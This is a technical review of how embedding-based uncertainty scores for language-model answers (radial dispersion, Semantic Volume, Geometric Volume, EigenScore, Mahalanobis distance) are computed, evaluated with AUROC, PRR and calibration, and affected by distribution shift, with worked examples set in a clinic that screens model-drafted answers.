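# Out-of-distribution robustness of embedding-based uncertainty estimators for language models

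## What these estimators measure, and what counts as a shift

An uncertainty estimator assigns a language model's answer a score meant to rise with the chance that the answer is wrong. Embedding-based estimators compute this score from vectors that represent text. Some measure how far apart the vectors of several answers to the same question are, some measure how close an answer's vector is to those of stored texts, and some are classifiers trained to predict errors. Developers usually tune an estimator on one set of questions, and users then ask it about other things. Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how much of its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones the estimator keeps when the questions change.

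A clinic might use a language model to draft answers to staff questions about drugs and diagnoses. If nobody has time to check every draft, the clinic needs software that holds back the doubtful ones for a pharmacist or physician. *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023) includes an early trial of this approach on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B answered each question 41 times, and its confidence was measured by how many runs agreed on an answer. With the least certain 45% of answers withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%. That leaves many questions for people to answer, and a better estimator would reach the same accuracy while withholding fewer.

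### From text to vectors

Agreement is harder to count in free text than in multiple-choice answers, because "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in different words. One remedy is to use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails or contradicts another, and to count two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* uses this method with 15 sampled answers per image and question, but with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 instead of a dedicated NLI model to check entailment. Comparing all 15 answers with each other requires checking 105 pairs in both directions.

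A sentence encoder needs only one pass per answer. It is a separate model that turns a text into a single vector, the text's embedding. As *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (2023) sets out, the encoder's transformer layers first produce a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. A pooling step then averages those vectors, or keeps only the one belonging to a special marker token. Developers train such encoders contrastively, a method that *SimCSE* (2021) describes as pulling the vectors of similar texts together and pushing the others apart. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

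$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}^{\top}\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Nothing in this training concerns truth. The encoder learns which texts resemble each other, and any link between resemblance and correctness has to come from how the estimator uses the vectors.

Hidden states are vectors computed inside the answering model, one for each token at each layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes each layer as adding its updates to a running vector, whose final version the model converts into next-token probabilities. An embedding requires only the text of the answer, whereas a hidden state requires access to the model's internals. A clinic that uses a commercial model over the internet will normally get little more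 than the text.

### Three families of estimator

A spread score samples several answers to the same question, embeds each one and measures how widely the embeddings scatter. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, sample ten answers and sum the distances of their embeddings from the average embedding. The idea is that a model without a stable answer will produce scattered ones. So a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a low uncertainty score. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), whose *Semantic Volume* is another spread score, acknowledge this limit and exclude errors made with high confidence from their scope.

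A reference score compares an answer with stored or retrieved texts. The clinic could keep a file of answers its pharmacists have approved and treat distance from those answers as a warning. Such a score can in principle catch a mistake the model repeats across samples, since it doesn't rely on disagreement between them, but it depends heavily on what the file contains.

Trained classifiers learn how vectors relate to errors from labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. A text classifier is a pretrained encoder fine-tuned to predict error from the question and answer, sometimes with a source document. Both need correctness labels for training, and all three families need them for testing.

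Those labels depend on how each study grades answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted an arithmetic answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly, but accepted a science answer if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) mainly used AlignScore, which scores answers on a graded scale using a model trained on NLI and claim-checking data. An estimator trained on one of these labels learns to predict errors as that grading method defines them.

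The common yardstick for all of them is maximum sequence probability (MSP), which needs no training. It uses the probability that the language model gave its own answer, the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Low probability means high uncertainty. The product shrinks with length whether or not the answer is any good: at 0.9 per token, five tokens give 0.59 and fifty give about 0.005. (Liang and colleagues, like much of the older literature, use "MSP" for maximum softmax probability, the largest entry in the distribution for a single token. The two are easy to confuse.)

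### Ranking errors and stating their probability

There is no agreed theory of what an uncertainty score should be. Liang and colleagues treat uncertainty as the dispersion of the model's predictive state, which has no ground truth. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, use a practical definition, under which an uncertainty score is any function from a question and an answer to a number, and is good to the extent that it gives right answers lower numbers than wrong ones. Of the 159 papers in Liang and colleagues' survey, 146 also evaluate scores against correctness, and 81 of those report only how well the scores rank answers.

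Ranking ability is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name it is just a count over pairs. In the form given by *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), with $W$ the set of wrong answers, $R$ the set of right ones and $u$ the uncertainty score,

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|W|\,|R|}\sum_{w\in W}\sum_{r\in R}\left[\mathbf{1}(u_w>u_r)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(u_w=u_r)\right].$$

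Suppose three wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each outrank two. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, here 7 of 9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is closer to what the clinic would actually do. It discards answers from the most uncertain downwards and tracks the quality of what remains:

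$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}},$$

where each AUC is the area under a curve of remaining quality against the share rejected. Zero means the score does no better than random rejection, 1 means it matches a perfect ordering, and a negative value means the clinic would do better to discard answers at random. PRR also works with graded correctness marks, which AUROC cannot use without a cut-off. The same six answers give these curves:

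| Answers rejected | Accuracy of the rest, ordered by the score | Perfect order | Random order (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Averaging each column to roughly approximate the area gives 0.71, 0.81 and 0.50, for a PRR of about 0.68. The second column dips because of the right answer that scored 0.7.

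Papers differ in where they stop the curve. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) runs it over all rejection rates from 0 to 1. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) stops at 75%, arguing that nobody would reject everything, and *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50% to keep heavy rejection from inflating the result. If the table ends at three rejected answers, the PRR of the same six scores falls from 0.68 to 0.31, so PRR values from two papers are comparable only if they use the same cut-off.

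AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten changes neither metric, but a clinician who read the new scores as probabilities of error would think every answer safe. Calibration is a separate property, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about one in ten answers given a 10% chance of error should be wrong. Expected calibration error, a common measure, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Liang and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the average accuracy has zero calibration error but is useless for ranking answers. In the six-answer example, a score of 0.5 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.5.

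In real data too, uncertainty scores can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on clinical questions from eleven specialties, scoring uncertainty by how much ten sampled responses disagreed. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest AUROC but was among the worst calibrated. Which property matters more depends on how a clinic uses the scores. A pharmacist who reviews answers starting with the most uncertain needs only the ranking, but a rule such as "hold anything with more than a 10% chance of error" needs calibrated probabilities. Converting distances between embeddings into such probabilities requires labelled answers.

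### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

Liang and colleagues distinguish the novelty of a question, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data, from the correctness of the answer. Novelty is a property of the input alone, so it doesn't establish whether the output is correct. For example, a model can answer a question about a rare disease correctly and get a routine dosing question wrong. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the rare disease question and miss the dosing error.

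Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are easy to confuse because the same distances can be used for both. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from a body of data, taking into account how much the data vary in each direction. Stacey and colleagues use it to estimate how far a test example lies from a probe's training data, and so how much to trust the probe. They also test probes that take such distances as inputs and predict errors directly. Testing whether a distance predicts errors requires correctness labels, because a distance can detect unfamiliar inputs without predicting errors.

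Ambiguous questions also complicate spread scores. A model asked "Who played Spiderman?" may name several actors, each correct for a different film, so the answers vary because the question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate task. They embed rewordings of the question instead of sampled answers, and recommend asking the user to clarify.

### The kinds of shift

New data can differ from an estimator's training or tuning data in several ways. The subject may change while the format stays the same, as when a clinic tunes an estimator on cardiology and then uses it for occupational therapy. The task may change from answering questions to summarising records. Answers may get longer, which lowers sequence probabilities and gives each sentence less weight in an averaged vector. The kind of error may also change, as when an estimator tuned on answers that contradict known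 facts is used on answers that contradict the document given to the model. Liang and colleagues also distinguish between these two kinds of error.

Finally, the clinic may replace the answering model. A probe takes one model's hidden states as input, and another model's vectors may differ in length and in what their coordinates represent, so the probe generally has to be retrained. A score built on a separate sentence encoder will still run on the new model's answers, but it may no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

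Researchers have not agreed on which of these changes to test. Stacey and colleagues found no two papers in their survey that used the same combination of OOD datasets, and 54% tested only one type of shift. Their own framework, ProbeDrift, holds the amount of training data fixed and changes where it comes from:

1. the training portion of the test dataset itself, which is the in-domain case;
2. a mixture of other datasets, some from the same task and some not;
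3. a single other dataset from the same task;
4. several datasets from a different task;
5. a single dataset from a different task.

They call the second setting "near-OOD" and regard the last as the furthest away. This ordering is sensible, but its steps mix several changes, as they acknowledge. When a probe moves from short trivia questions to news summaries, the task, subjects and level of difficulty all change, and the outputs get longer. A drop in PRR therefore shows that the probe did not transfer, but not which of those changes was responsible.

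### Shift for a score that nobody trained

Data can be out-of-distribution even for spread scores labelled "training-free". Li and colleagues use that label for Semantic Volume, but the method relies on a trained encoder, a step that compresses the embeddings to their main directions of variation, and a threshold tuned on 100 labelled examples from the dataset under test. They note that the median score could replace the tuned threshold. That would remove the need for labels, but it would flag about half of all answers whatever the true error rate.

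The encoder has limits too. Nguyen and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, popular encoder. Its model card, reproduced in Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, lists sentences and short paragraphs as its intended use, and by default the encoder cuts off text after 256 word pieces. If the clinic's model writes a two-page summary, a mistake on the second page does not affect the embedding. The encoder's repository, Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, lists 21 datasets and one language, English.

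Changing the encoder changes the estimator, even if the name stays the same. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) includes both of these spread scores as baselines, but computes them with a newer encoder, E5-Omni, and uses a different distance measure for radial dispersion from the one Nguyen and colleagues preferred. The scores also depend on the number of samples and the sampling temperature, which controls how freely the model varies its wording. Nguyen and colleagues used ten samples at temperature 1, and changing either setting will produce a different range of scores from the same model.

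Thresholds are probably the easiest part to overlook, because AUROC and PRR don't use them. A score can still rank answers well on new data when all its values have risen, but a fixed threshold will then flag far too many of them. Bakman and colleagues measured how far thresholds missed their intended detection rate. For one untrained score, the average miss on trivia questions grew from 0.04 to 0.19 when the threshold was set on mathematics problems instead of other trivia questions.

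For an untrained score, "in-domain" has to be judged separately for each fitted part. For example, if a Dutch clinic tunes its threshold on its own Dutch questions but uses an encoder built for English, those questions are in-domain for the threshold but not for the encoder.

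## Building a score from the spread of sampled answers

A spread score needs only the text of the model's answers and a sentence encoder, which is less than the other two kinds of estimator need. The clinic would build one in six steps.

1. Generate the answer that staff will read, at temperature 0 or close to it.
2. Ask the model the same question $N$ more times at a higher temperature, so that its answers can vary.
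3. Run each of the $N$ sampled answers through the encoder.
4. Divide each embedding by its own length, which leaves $N$ vectors of length 1 that differ only in direction.
5. Compute one number that grows as the vectors move apart.
6. Hold back the answer from step 1 if that number exceeds a threshold.

The calculation doesn't use the answer from step 1. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, and Nguyen and colleagues both grade one answer and measure the spread of others. So the score is a property of the question, and any answer the model might have given in step 1 would receive the same score.

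All such scores assume that disagreement between samples signals error. They miss errors that the model repeats in every sample, and they can raise false alarms because even an unambiguous question may have many right answers. If a model is asked to name a beta blocker, for example, ten samples may name several different drugs, all correctly. Phillips and colleagues accept both limits and call the spread of answers a proxy for the risk of hallucination.

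### Four measures of spread

Let $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_N$ be the unit vectors from step 4 and $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ their average, the centroid. Radial dispersion, the measure that Nguyen and colleagues propose, adds up the distances from the centroid:

$$\text{RDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\mathbf{u}_i-\bar{\mathbf{u}}\|_1 .$$

The subscript 1 denotes the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. A weighted version, $\text{RDS}_w$, multiplies each distance by the probability the model gave that answer, rescaled so that the $N$ weights sum to 1. The centroid is computed with the same weights. This version requires token probabilities as well as the text.

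Semantic Volume starts from the Gram matrix $G$, whose entry $G_{ij}=\mathbf{u}_i^{\top}\mathbf{u}_j$ is the cosine between answers $i$ and $j$. Its determinant is the squared volume of the slanted box (parallelepiped) that has the vectors as edges. For two answers at an angle $\theta$ the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta=\sin^2\theta$, the squared area of a parallelogram. The box is flat when the vectors coincide and largest when they are perpendicular. Li and colleagues take the logarithm,

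$$\text{SV}=\log\det(G+\epsilon I),\qquad \epsilon=10^{-10},$$

where the small $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite when two answers are identical.

Geometric Volume, from Phillips and colleagues, depends on the outermost answers. A method called archetypal analysis finds $K$ points, the archetypes, near the edge of the cloud of embeddings. Each archetype must be a weighted average of the answers, and each answer must be roughly a weighted average of the archetypes. With the answers as the rows of $X$, the algorithm searches for the weights $A$ and $B$ that minimise

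$$\|X-ABX\|_F^2 ,$$

where all weights are non-negative and each row sums to 1. The archetypes are the rows of $BX$. They form the corners of a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, and the score is the logarithm of its volume divided by its dimension $m=K-1$:

$$H_G=\frac{1}{m}\log(\text{Vol}+\epsilon),\qquad \text{Vol}=\frac{1}{m!}\sqrt{\det(E^{\top}E)} .$$

The columns of $E$ are the edges running from the first archetype to each of the others.

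The case for using a volume comes from information theory. Suppose the embeddings of all the answers a model might give follow a density $p$ inside a region of volume $V$. Then

$$H(p)=\log V-D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform})\le\log V ,$$

because the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far $p$ is from an even spread over the region, is never negative. A small volume therefore forces the entropy $H(p)$ to be low. A large volume doesn't force it to be high, since a few stray answers can stretch the simplex while most answers stay in one corner. The bound also assumes that the simplex covers everything the model might say, and in practice the simplex comes from twenty samples.

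Phillips and colleagues also prove that a parallelepiped built on the same edges has $m!$ times the volume of the simplex, and present this as an advantage over Semantic Volume. With a fixed number of archetypes, this factor is the same for every question, so it shifts all the log-volumes equally and doesn't change the ranking or AUROC. Any improvement in ranking has to come from the choice of archetypes or from measuring edges between answers, whereas Semantic Volume measures vectors from the origin.

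The last measure is semantic isotropy. Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, divide the Gram matrix by $N$, so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to 1 like probabilities, and compute their entropy, which physicists call the von Neumann entropy. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{I}=-\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i .$$

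If all the answer embeddings point the same way, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 0. If they are all perpendicular, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and the score is 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried the log-determinant and found that the entropy worked better, though they tested only on long answers.

### One example worked through

Suppose the clinic's model answers a question four times and the embeddings of every pair of answers have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The Gram matrix then has 1 along its diagonal and 0.9 everywhere else. A four-by-four matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $c$ elsewhere has one eigenvalue of $1+3c$ and three of $1-c$, so the eigenvalues here are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

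- **Radius.** The squared length of the centroid is the average of all 16 entries, 0.925. Each answer lies at an ordinary Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{1-0.925}=0.27$ from the centroid.
- **Determinant.** The product of the eigenvalues is $3.7\times0.1^3=0.0037$.
- **Simplex volume.** With the four answers themselves as archetypes, $\det(E^{\top}E)=0.004$ and the volume is $\sqrt{0.004}/6=0.011$.
- **Normalised entropy.** Dividing the eigenvalues by 4 gives 0.925 and three of 0.025. Their entropy is 0.349, and dividing by $\log 4=1.386$ gives 0.25.

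The table adds two more sets of answers. The second has four scattered answers, with a cosine of 0.3 between every pair. The third is the same except that its fourth answer is an exact copy of its first.

| | Four close answers (cosine 0.9) | Four scattered answers (cosine 0.3) | Scattered, with one exact repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Euclidean radius | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gram determinant | 0.0037 | 0.65 | 0 |
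| Semantic Volume (with $\epsilon$) | −5.6 | −0.4 | −22.6 |
| Simplex volume | 0.011 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The measures agree on the first two sets but not on the third. The radius and the entropy fall somewhat, as one would hope, since two of the four answers now agree. The determinant drops to zero because a box with two identical edge vectors has no volume, so Semantic Volume ranks this set as far more certain than four near-paraphrases.

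Short answers often repeat exactly. Asked which country the Ebro is in, the small Llama model that Li and colleagues tested answered "Spain" in all five of the samples they print. Asked about Tipperary, it answered "Ireland" four times and "Republic of Ireland" once. If those two phrases have a cosine similarity of 0.9, that one rewording puts the Tipperary set about 21 points above the Ebro set, four times the gap between the first two columns of the table. On one-word answers, then, Semantic Volume comes close to counting distinct strings, which is a reasonable way to measure uncertainty but has little to do with how far apart the answers are in meaning. Li and colleagues report that exact repetition was rare in their data, which is hard to reconcile with the examples they chose.

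### Semantic entropy and EigenScore

Semantic entropy measures disagreement without embeddings. According to Li and colleagues, it goes back to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023. It uses an NLI model to cluster the sampled answers that entail each other. If cluster $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, the discrete version of the score is

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\log\frac{n_k}{N}.$$

A set of ten answers scores 0.80 if it splits into clusters of seven, two and one. The score is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ.

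Clustering answers by meaning discards both the differences in wording within a cluster and the distance between clusters. Merging "Ireland" with "Republic of Ireland" is usually right. But without the distance between clusters, a model whose answers are split between two similar drugs gets the same score as one whose answers are split between a drug and an operation. Spread scores retain both kinds of information, and the encoder determines how much each one counts.

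Kernel language entropy is a hybrid that keeps degrees of similarity but relies on an NLI model to judge them. According to *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026), kernel language entropy builds a graph whose connections are NLI judgements and takes the von Neumann entropy of a matrix derived from that graph. Semantic isotropy applies the same kind of entropy to cosine similarities, so it avoids the pairwise NLI checks.

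EigenScore gets its vectors from inside the answering model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the model's middle layer, arrange the $K$ vectors as the columns of $Z$, and compute

$$\text{EigenScore}=\frac{1}{K}\log\det\!\left(Z^{\top}J_dZ+\alpha I\right),\qquad \alpha=0.001 .$$

This method is close to Semantic Volume but uses hidden states instead of embeddings. $J_d$ is a centring matrix. The method also clips the most extreme 0.2% of activations at each end. The clipping is meant to catch answers that are wrong but consistent, and it improved AUROC by about one point.

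The tests of EigenScore used LLaMA and OPT models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, which are old by now. With LLaMA-7B, EigenScore beat every baseline on CoQA and SQuAD, two datasets that supply a passage to read, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, sampling gave no advantage over perplexity, which is an average over token probabilities and needs only a single answer. EigenScore reached 0.83 and perplexity reached 0.84.

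### One name, several formulas

Papers that compare these scores often compute them differently from the original papers. For example, Li and colleagues apply their formula to the embeddings unchanged, whereas *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* subtracts the average embedding first. Centred vectors always sum to zero, so the determinant of their Gram matrix is zero and only $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite. With $\epsilon=10^{-10}$, the four close answers in the table would score −29.9 instead of −5.6, and the scattered ones −24.1 instead of −0.4. The scattered answers still score higher, but a threshold tuned for one version would not work for the other. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) notes that versions also differ in which matrix goes into the determinant.

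Later versions of EigenScore differ even more from the original. The matrix $J_d$ subtracts from each vector the mean of its own coordinates rather than the average answer. The benchmark *OpenHalDet* (2026) centres across answers and averages over all tokens at the last layer. Chen and colleagues had found that the last layer worked clearly worse than the middle ones, and that averaging tokens worked worse than using the last token, so a poor result for this version is only weak evidence against theirs. Nguyen and colleagues define EigenScore as the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the average squared distance from the centroid. Because a trace adds eigenvalues while a determinant multiplies them, the two can rank questions differently.

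The definition of radial dispersion also varies. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* averages Euclidean distances, like the radius in the worked example. Averaging instead of summing is harmless as long as $N$ is fixed. Switching from $\ell_1$ to Euclidean distance is a larger change. The $\ell_1$ distance depends on the encoder's coordinate axes, so two encoders that give the same cosine similarities could still produce different scores. With 384 coordinates, the $\ell_1$ distance can be anywhere from 1 to about 20 times the Euclidean distance.

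### Choosing the settings

More samples help up to a point. On TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found that the AUROC of Geometric Volume rose from 0.705 with five samples to 0.731 with ten, 0.744 with fifteen and 0.752 with twenty. Chen and colleagues saw results improve up to about fifteen samples and then plateau. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with Falcon3-7B, radial dispersion on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.602 with five samples to 0.675 with both ten and twenty. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it rose from 0.866 to 0.947 and then fell to 0.913, which looks more like noise than a real optimum. Ten to twenty samples seems a reasonable choice. Most of the computation goes into sampling, since Li and colleagues needed only about three minutes on one GPU to embed the answers to 5,000 questions.

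The sampling temperature has to be high enough that answers vary when the model is uncertain, but low enough that they stay consistent when it knows the answer well. At temperature 0, the samples would be nearly identical, so every score would be minimal. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 and found that EigenScore lost much of its discrimination above 1. Most of the others use 1, largely by convention. Phillips and colleagues followed earlier papers and tested no other value because a second temperature would have doubled their computing costs.

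A larger encoder is not clearly better. Li and colleagues tried two larger encoders in place of their 1.5-billion-parameter one in experiments on ambiguous questions, and accuracy stayed within about one percentage point, though specialist text is a harder test of the encoder.

Dimension reduction, usually by principal component analysis (PCA), matters mainly for the volume measures. Li and colleagues reduced 1,536 dimensions to 20 and got better results than with the full vectors, though the best number of dimensions differed between tasks. Phillips and colleagues found that two dimensions were too few (0.692) and that anything from five (0.746) to fifteen (0.753) worked about equally well. Varying the number of archetypes between 4 and 16 made no difference. For Semantic Volume, the dimension should be no smaller than $N$, since twenty vectors in ten dimensions always have a determinant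 of zero and $\epsilon$ has to replace ten of the eigenvalues.

If the PCA is fitted separately to the answers for each question, it carries nothing over from one dataset to the next. A projection fitted once to a whole dataset may discard the directions that matter on a new subject.

Phillips and colleagues set the threshold on a labelled tenth of each dataset. Like Li and colleagues, they choose the value that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a test set in which half the answers are wrong, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.667, so a clinic that saw only the F1 might think a detector worked when it did no better than chance. In their results, for example, Semantic Volume with Qwen3-8B on science questions has an F1 of 0.666 but an AUROC of 0.481, slightly worse than chance.

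### Discrimination on short answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested radial dispersion on two science datasets, GPQA and the easier SciQ, and two arithmetic ones, simple sums and the SVAMP word problems. The answers came from four open models: Falcon3-7B, Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four models. Self-consistency is the share of samples that differ from the most common answer. Degree averages the disagreement between pairs of samples. EigenEmbed is the average squared Euclidean distance from the centroid, computed with the same encoder as radial dispersion.

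| Method | GPQA | SciQ | Simple sums | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (MSP) | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.648 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.506 | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.823 |
| Self-consistency | 0.537 | 0.732 | 0.859 | 0.895 |
| Degree | 0.612 | 0.726 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| EigenEmbed | 0.637 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.879 |
| Radial dispersion | 0.648 | 0.756 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Weighted radial dispersion | 0.660 | 0.759 | 0.876 | 0.895 |

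Radial dispersion averages 0.789 across all sixteen combinations of model and dataset, and its weighted version averages 0.797. Nguyen and colleagues write that their scores perform best in every setting, but one of the two versions leads in only twelve of the sixteen in their results.

How much the geometry adds depends on the kind of answer. On math word problems, where the answer is a number, counting matching answers (self-consistency) does as well as the best embedding score. On GPQA, answers seldom match exactly, self-consistency is close to guessing, and embedding scores do better. But the best average there is only 0.66, so about one in three pairs of a right and a wrong answer is ranked in the wrong order. Free-text questions at a clinic are probably more like GPQA than like math word problems.

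Some of the baseline results may be unreliable. For both Llama models, sequence probability and its length-normalised version have identical AUROCs on all four datasets. This would be surprising if the answers differed in length, so the two columns may hold the same quantity. EigenScore averages 0.636 over the twelve combinations for which it has a result, while EigenEmbed averages 0.782 on the same twelve. An external encoder may work better than hidden states, or this implementation of EigenScore may just be weak.

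The theoretical argument for radial dispersion over EigenEmbed is also weaker than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues point out that EigenEmbed reaches its ceiling of 1 when the answers form opposing groups and the centroid falls to zero. But the Euclidean version of radial dispersion reaches its ceiling, $N$, at the same point, because every unit vector is then at distance 1 from the centroid. The $\ell_1$ version can still vary there, but only with the layout of the encoder's coordinates. The measured gaps are also small: 0.776 for EigenEmbed, 0.782 for Euclidean radial dispersion and 0.789 for the $\ell_1$ version.

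Phillips and colleagues tested Geometric Volume on two short-answer datasets, among others. They built sets of 1,000 TriviaQA answers and 400 answers to ScienceQA multiple-choice questions, with half of each set wrong, and repeated every experiment three times. One baseline, P(true), involves asking the model whether its answer is correct.

| Dataset and answering model | P(true) | Semantic entropy | Semantic Volume | Geometric Volume |
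|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | 0.658 | 0.753 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.749 | 0.767 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.808 | 0.821 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3.1-8B | 0.582 | 0.769 | 0.727 | 0.754 |
| ScienceQA, GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | 0.653 | 0.579 | 0.688 |
| ScienceQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.761 | 0.692 | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| ScienceQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.666 | 0.589 | 0.481 | 0.672 |
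| ScienceQA, Llama3.1-8B | 0.691 | 0.770 | 0.754 | 0.816 |

Geometric Volume beats Semantic Volume in all eight rows, so the archetypes, or the switch to edges between answers, seem to help. It also beats semantic entropy on ScienceQA with every model, but on TriviaQA each method wins with two models, by one or two points. Those TriviaQA differences are too small to choose a method by. With 1,000 balanced answers, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, and scoring both methods on the same questions makes the comparison only somewhat more precise. Simply asking the model works best in three of the eight rows.

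The two Semantic Volume results on TriviaQA don't agree. Li and colleagues reported 0.797 for Semantic Volume and 0.739 for semantic entropy, with answers from Llama3.2-1B. When Phillips and colleagues ran both methods, semantic entropy scored higher with all four of their models, by up to four points. Both groups drew twenty samples at temperature 1 and marked an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L score fell below 0.3, so the most likely reasons for the reversal are differences in the answering model and implementation details. A clinic choosing a score would face both differences too.

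## Building a score from distance or direction to reference texts

A reference score is computed by comparing the answer that staff will read with a reference text, so two answers to the same question can get different scores. For the clinic, the reference text could be its file of approved answers or a drug leaflet included in the model's prompt. Unlike a spread score, a reference score requires no extra samples.

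### Mahalanobis distance

Let $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_n$ be the vectors of the reference texts. Their mean and covariance are

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{x}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu})(\mathbf{x}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top},$$

and the Mahalanobis distance of a new vector $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$\text{MD}(\mathbf{x})=(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}).$$

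Papers on language models usually omit the square root that would make this a true distance. The formula comes from fitting a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to the reference vectors. The negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density at $\mathbf{x}$ is half of $\text{MD}(\mathbf{x})$ plus a constant, so a large distance means an improbable vector. The distance also equals $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the reference data along the $d$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $l_d$ is how far $\mathbf{x}$ lies from the mean in that direction. A deviation therefore counts for more in directions where the reference texts vary little.

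Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and the clinic had four approved answers, at (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). Their mean is (5, 5), and

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}5&-4\\-4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 across it. A new answer A at (9, 9) is at a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{32}=5.66$ from the mean, and an answer B at (7, 3) is at a distance of $\sqrt{8}=2.83$. But A deviates in the direction in which approved answers vary most, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $32/9=3.56$, while B's is $8/1=8$. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranks B as more unusual than A, the reverse of the Euclidean ranking.

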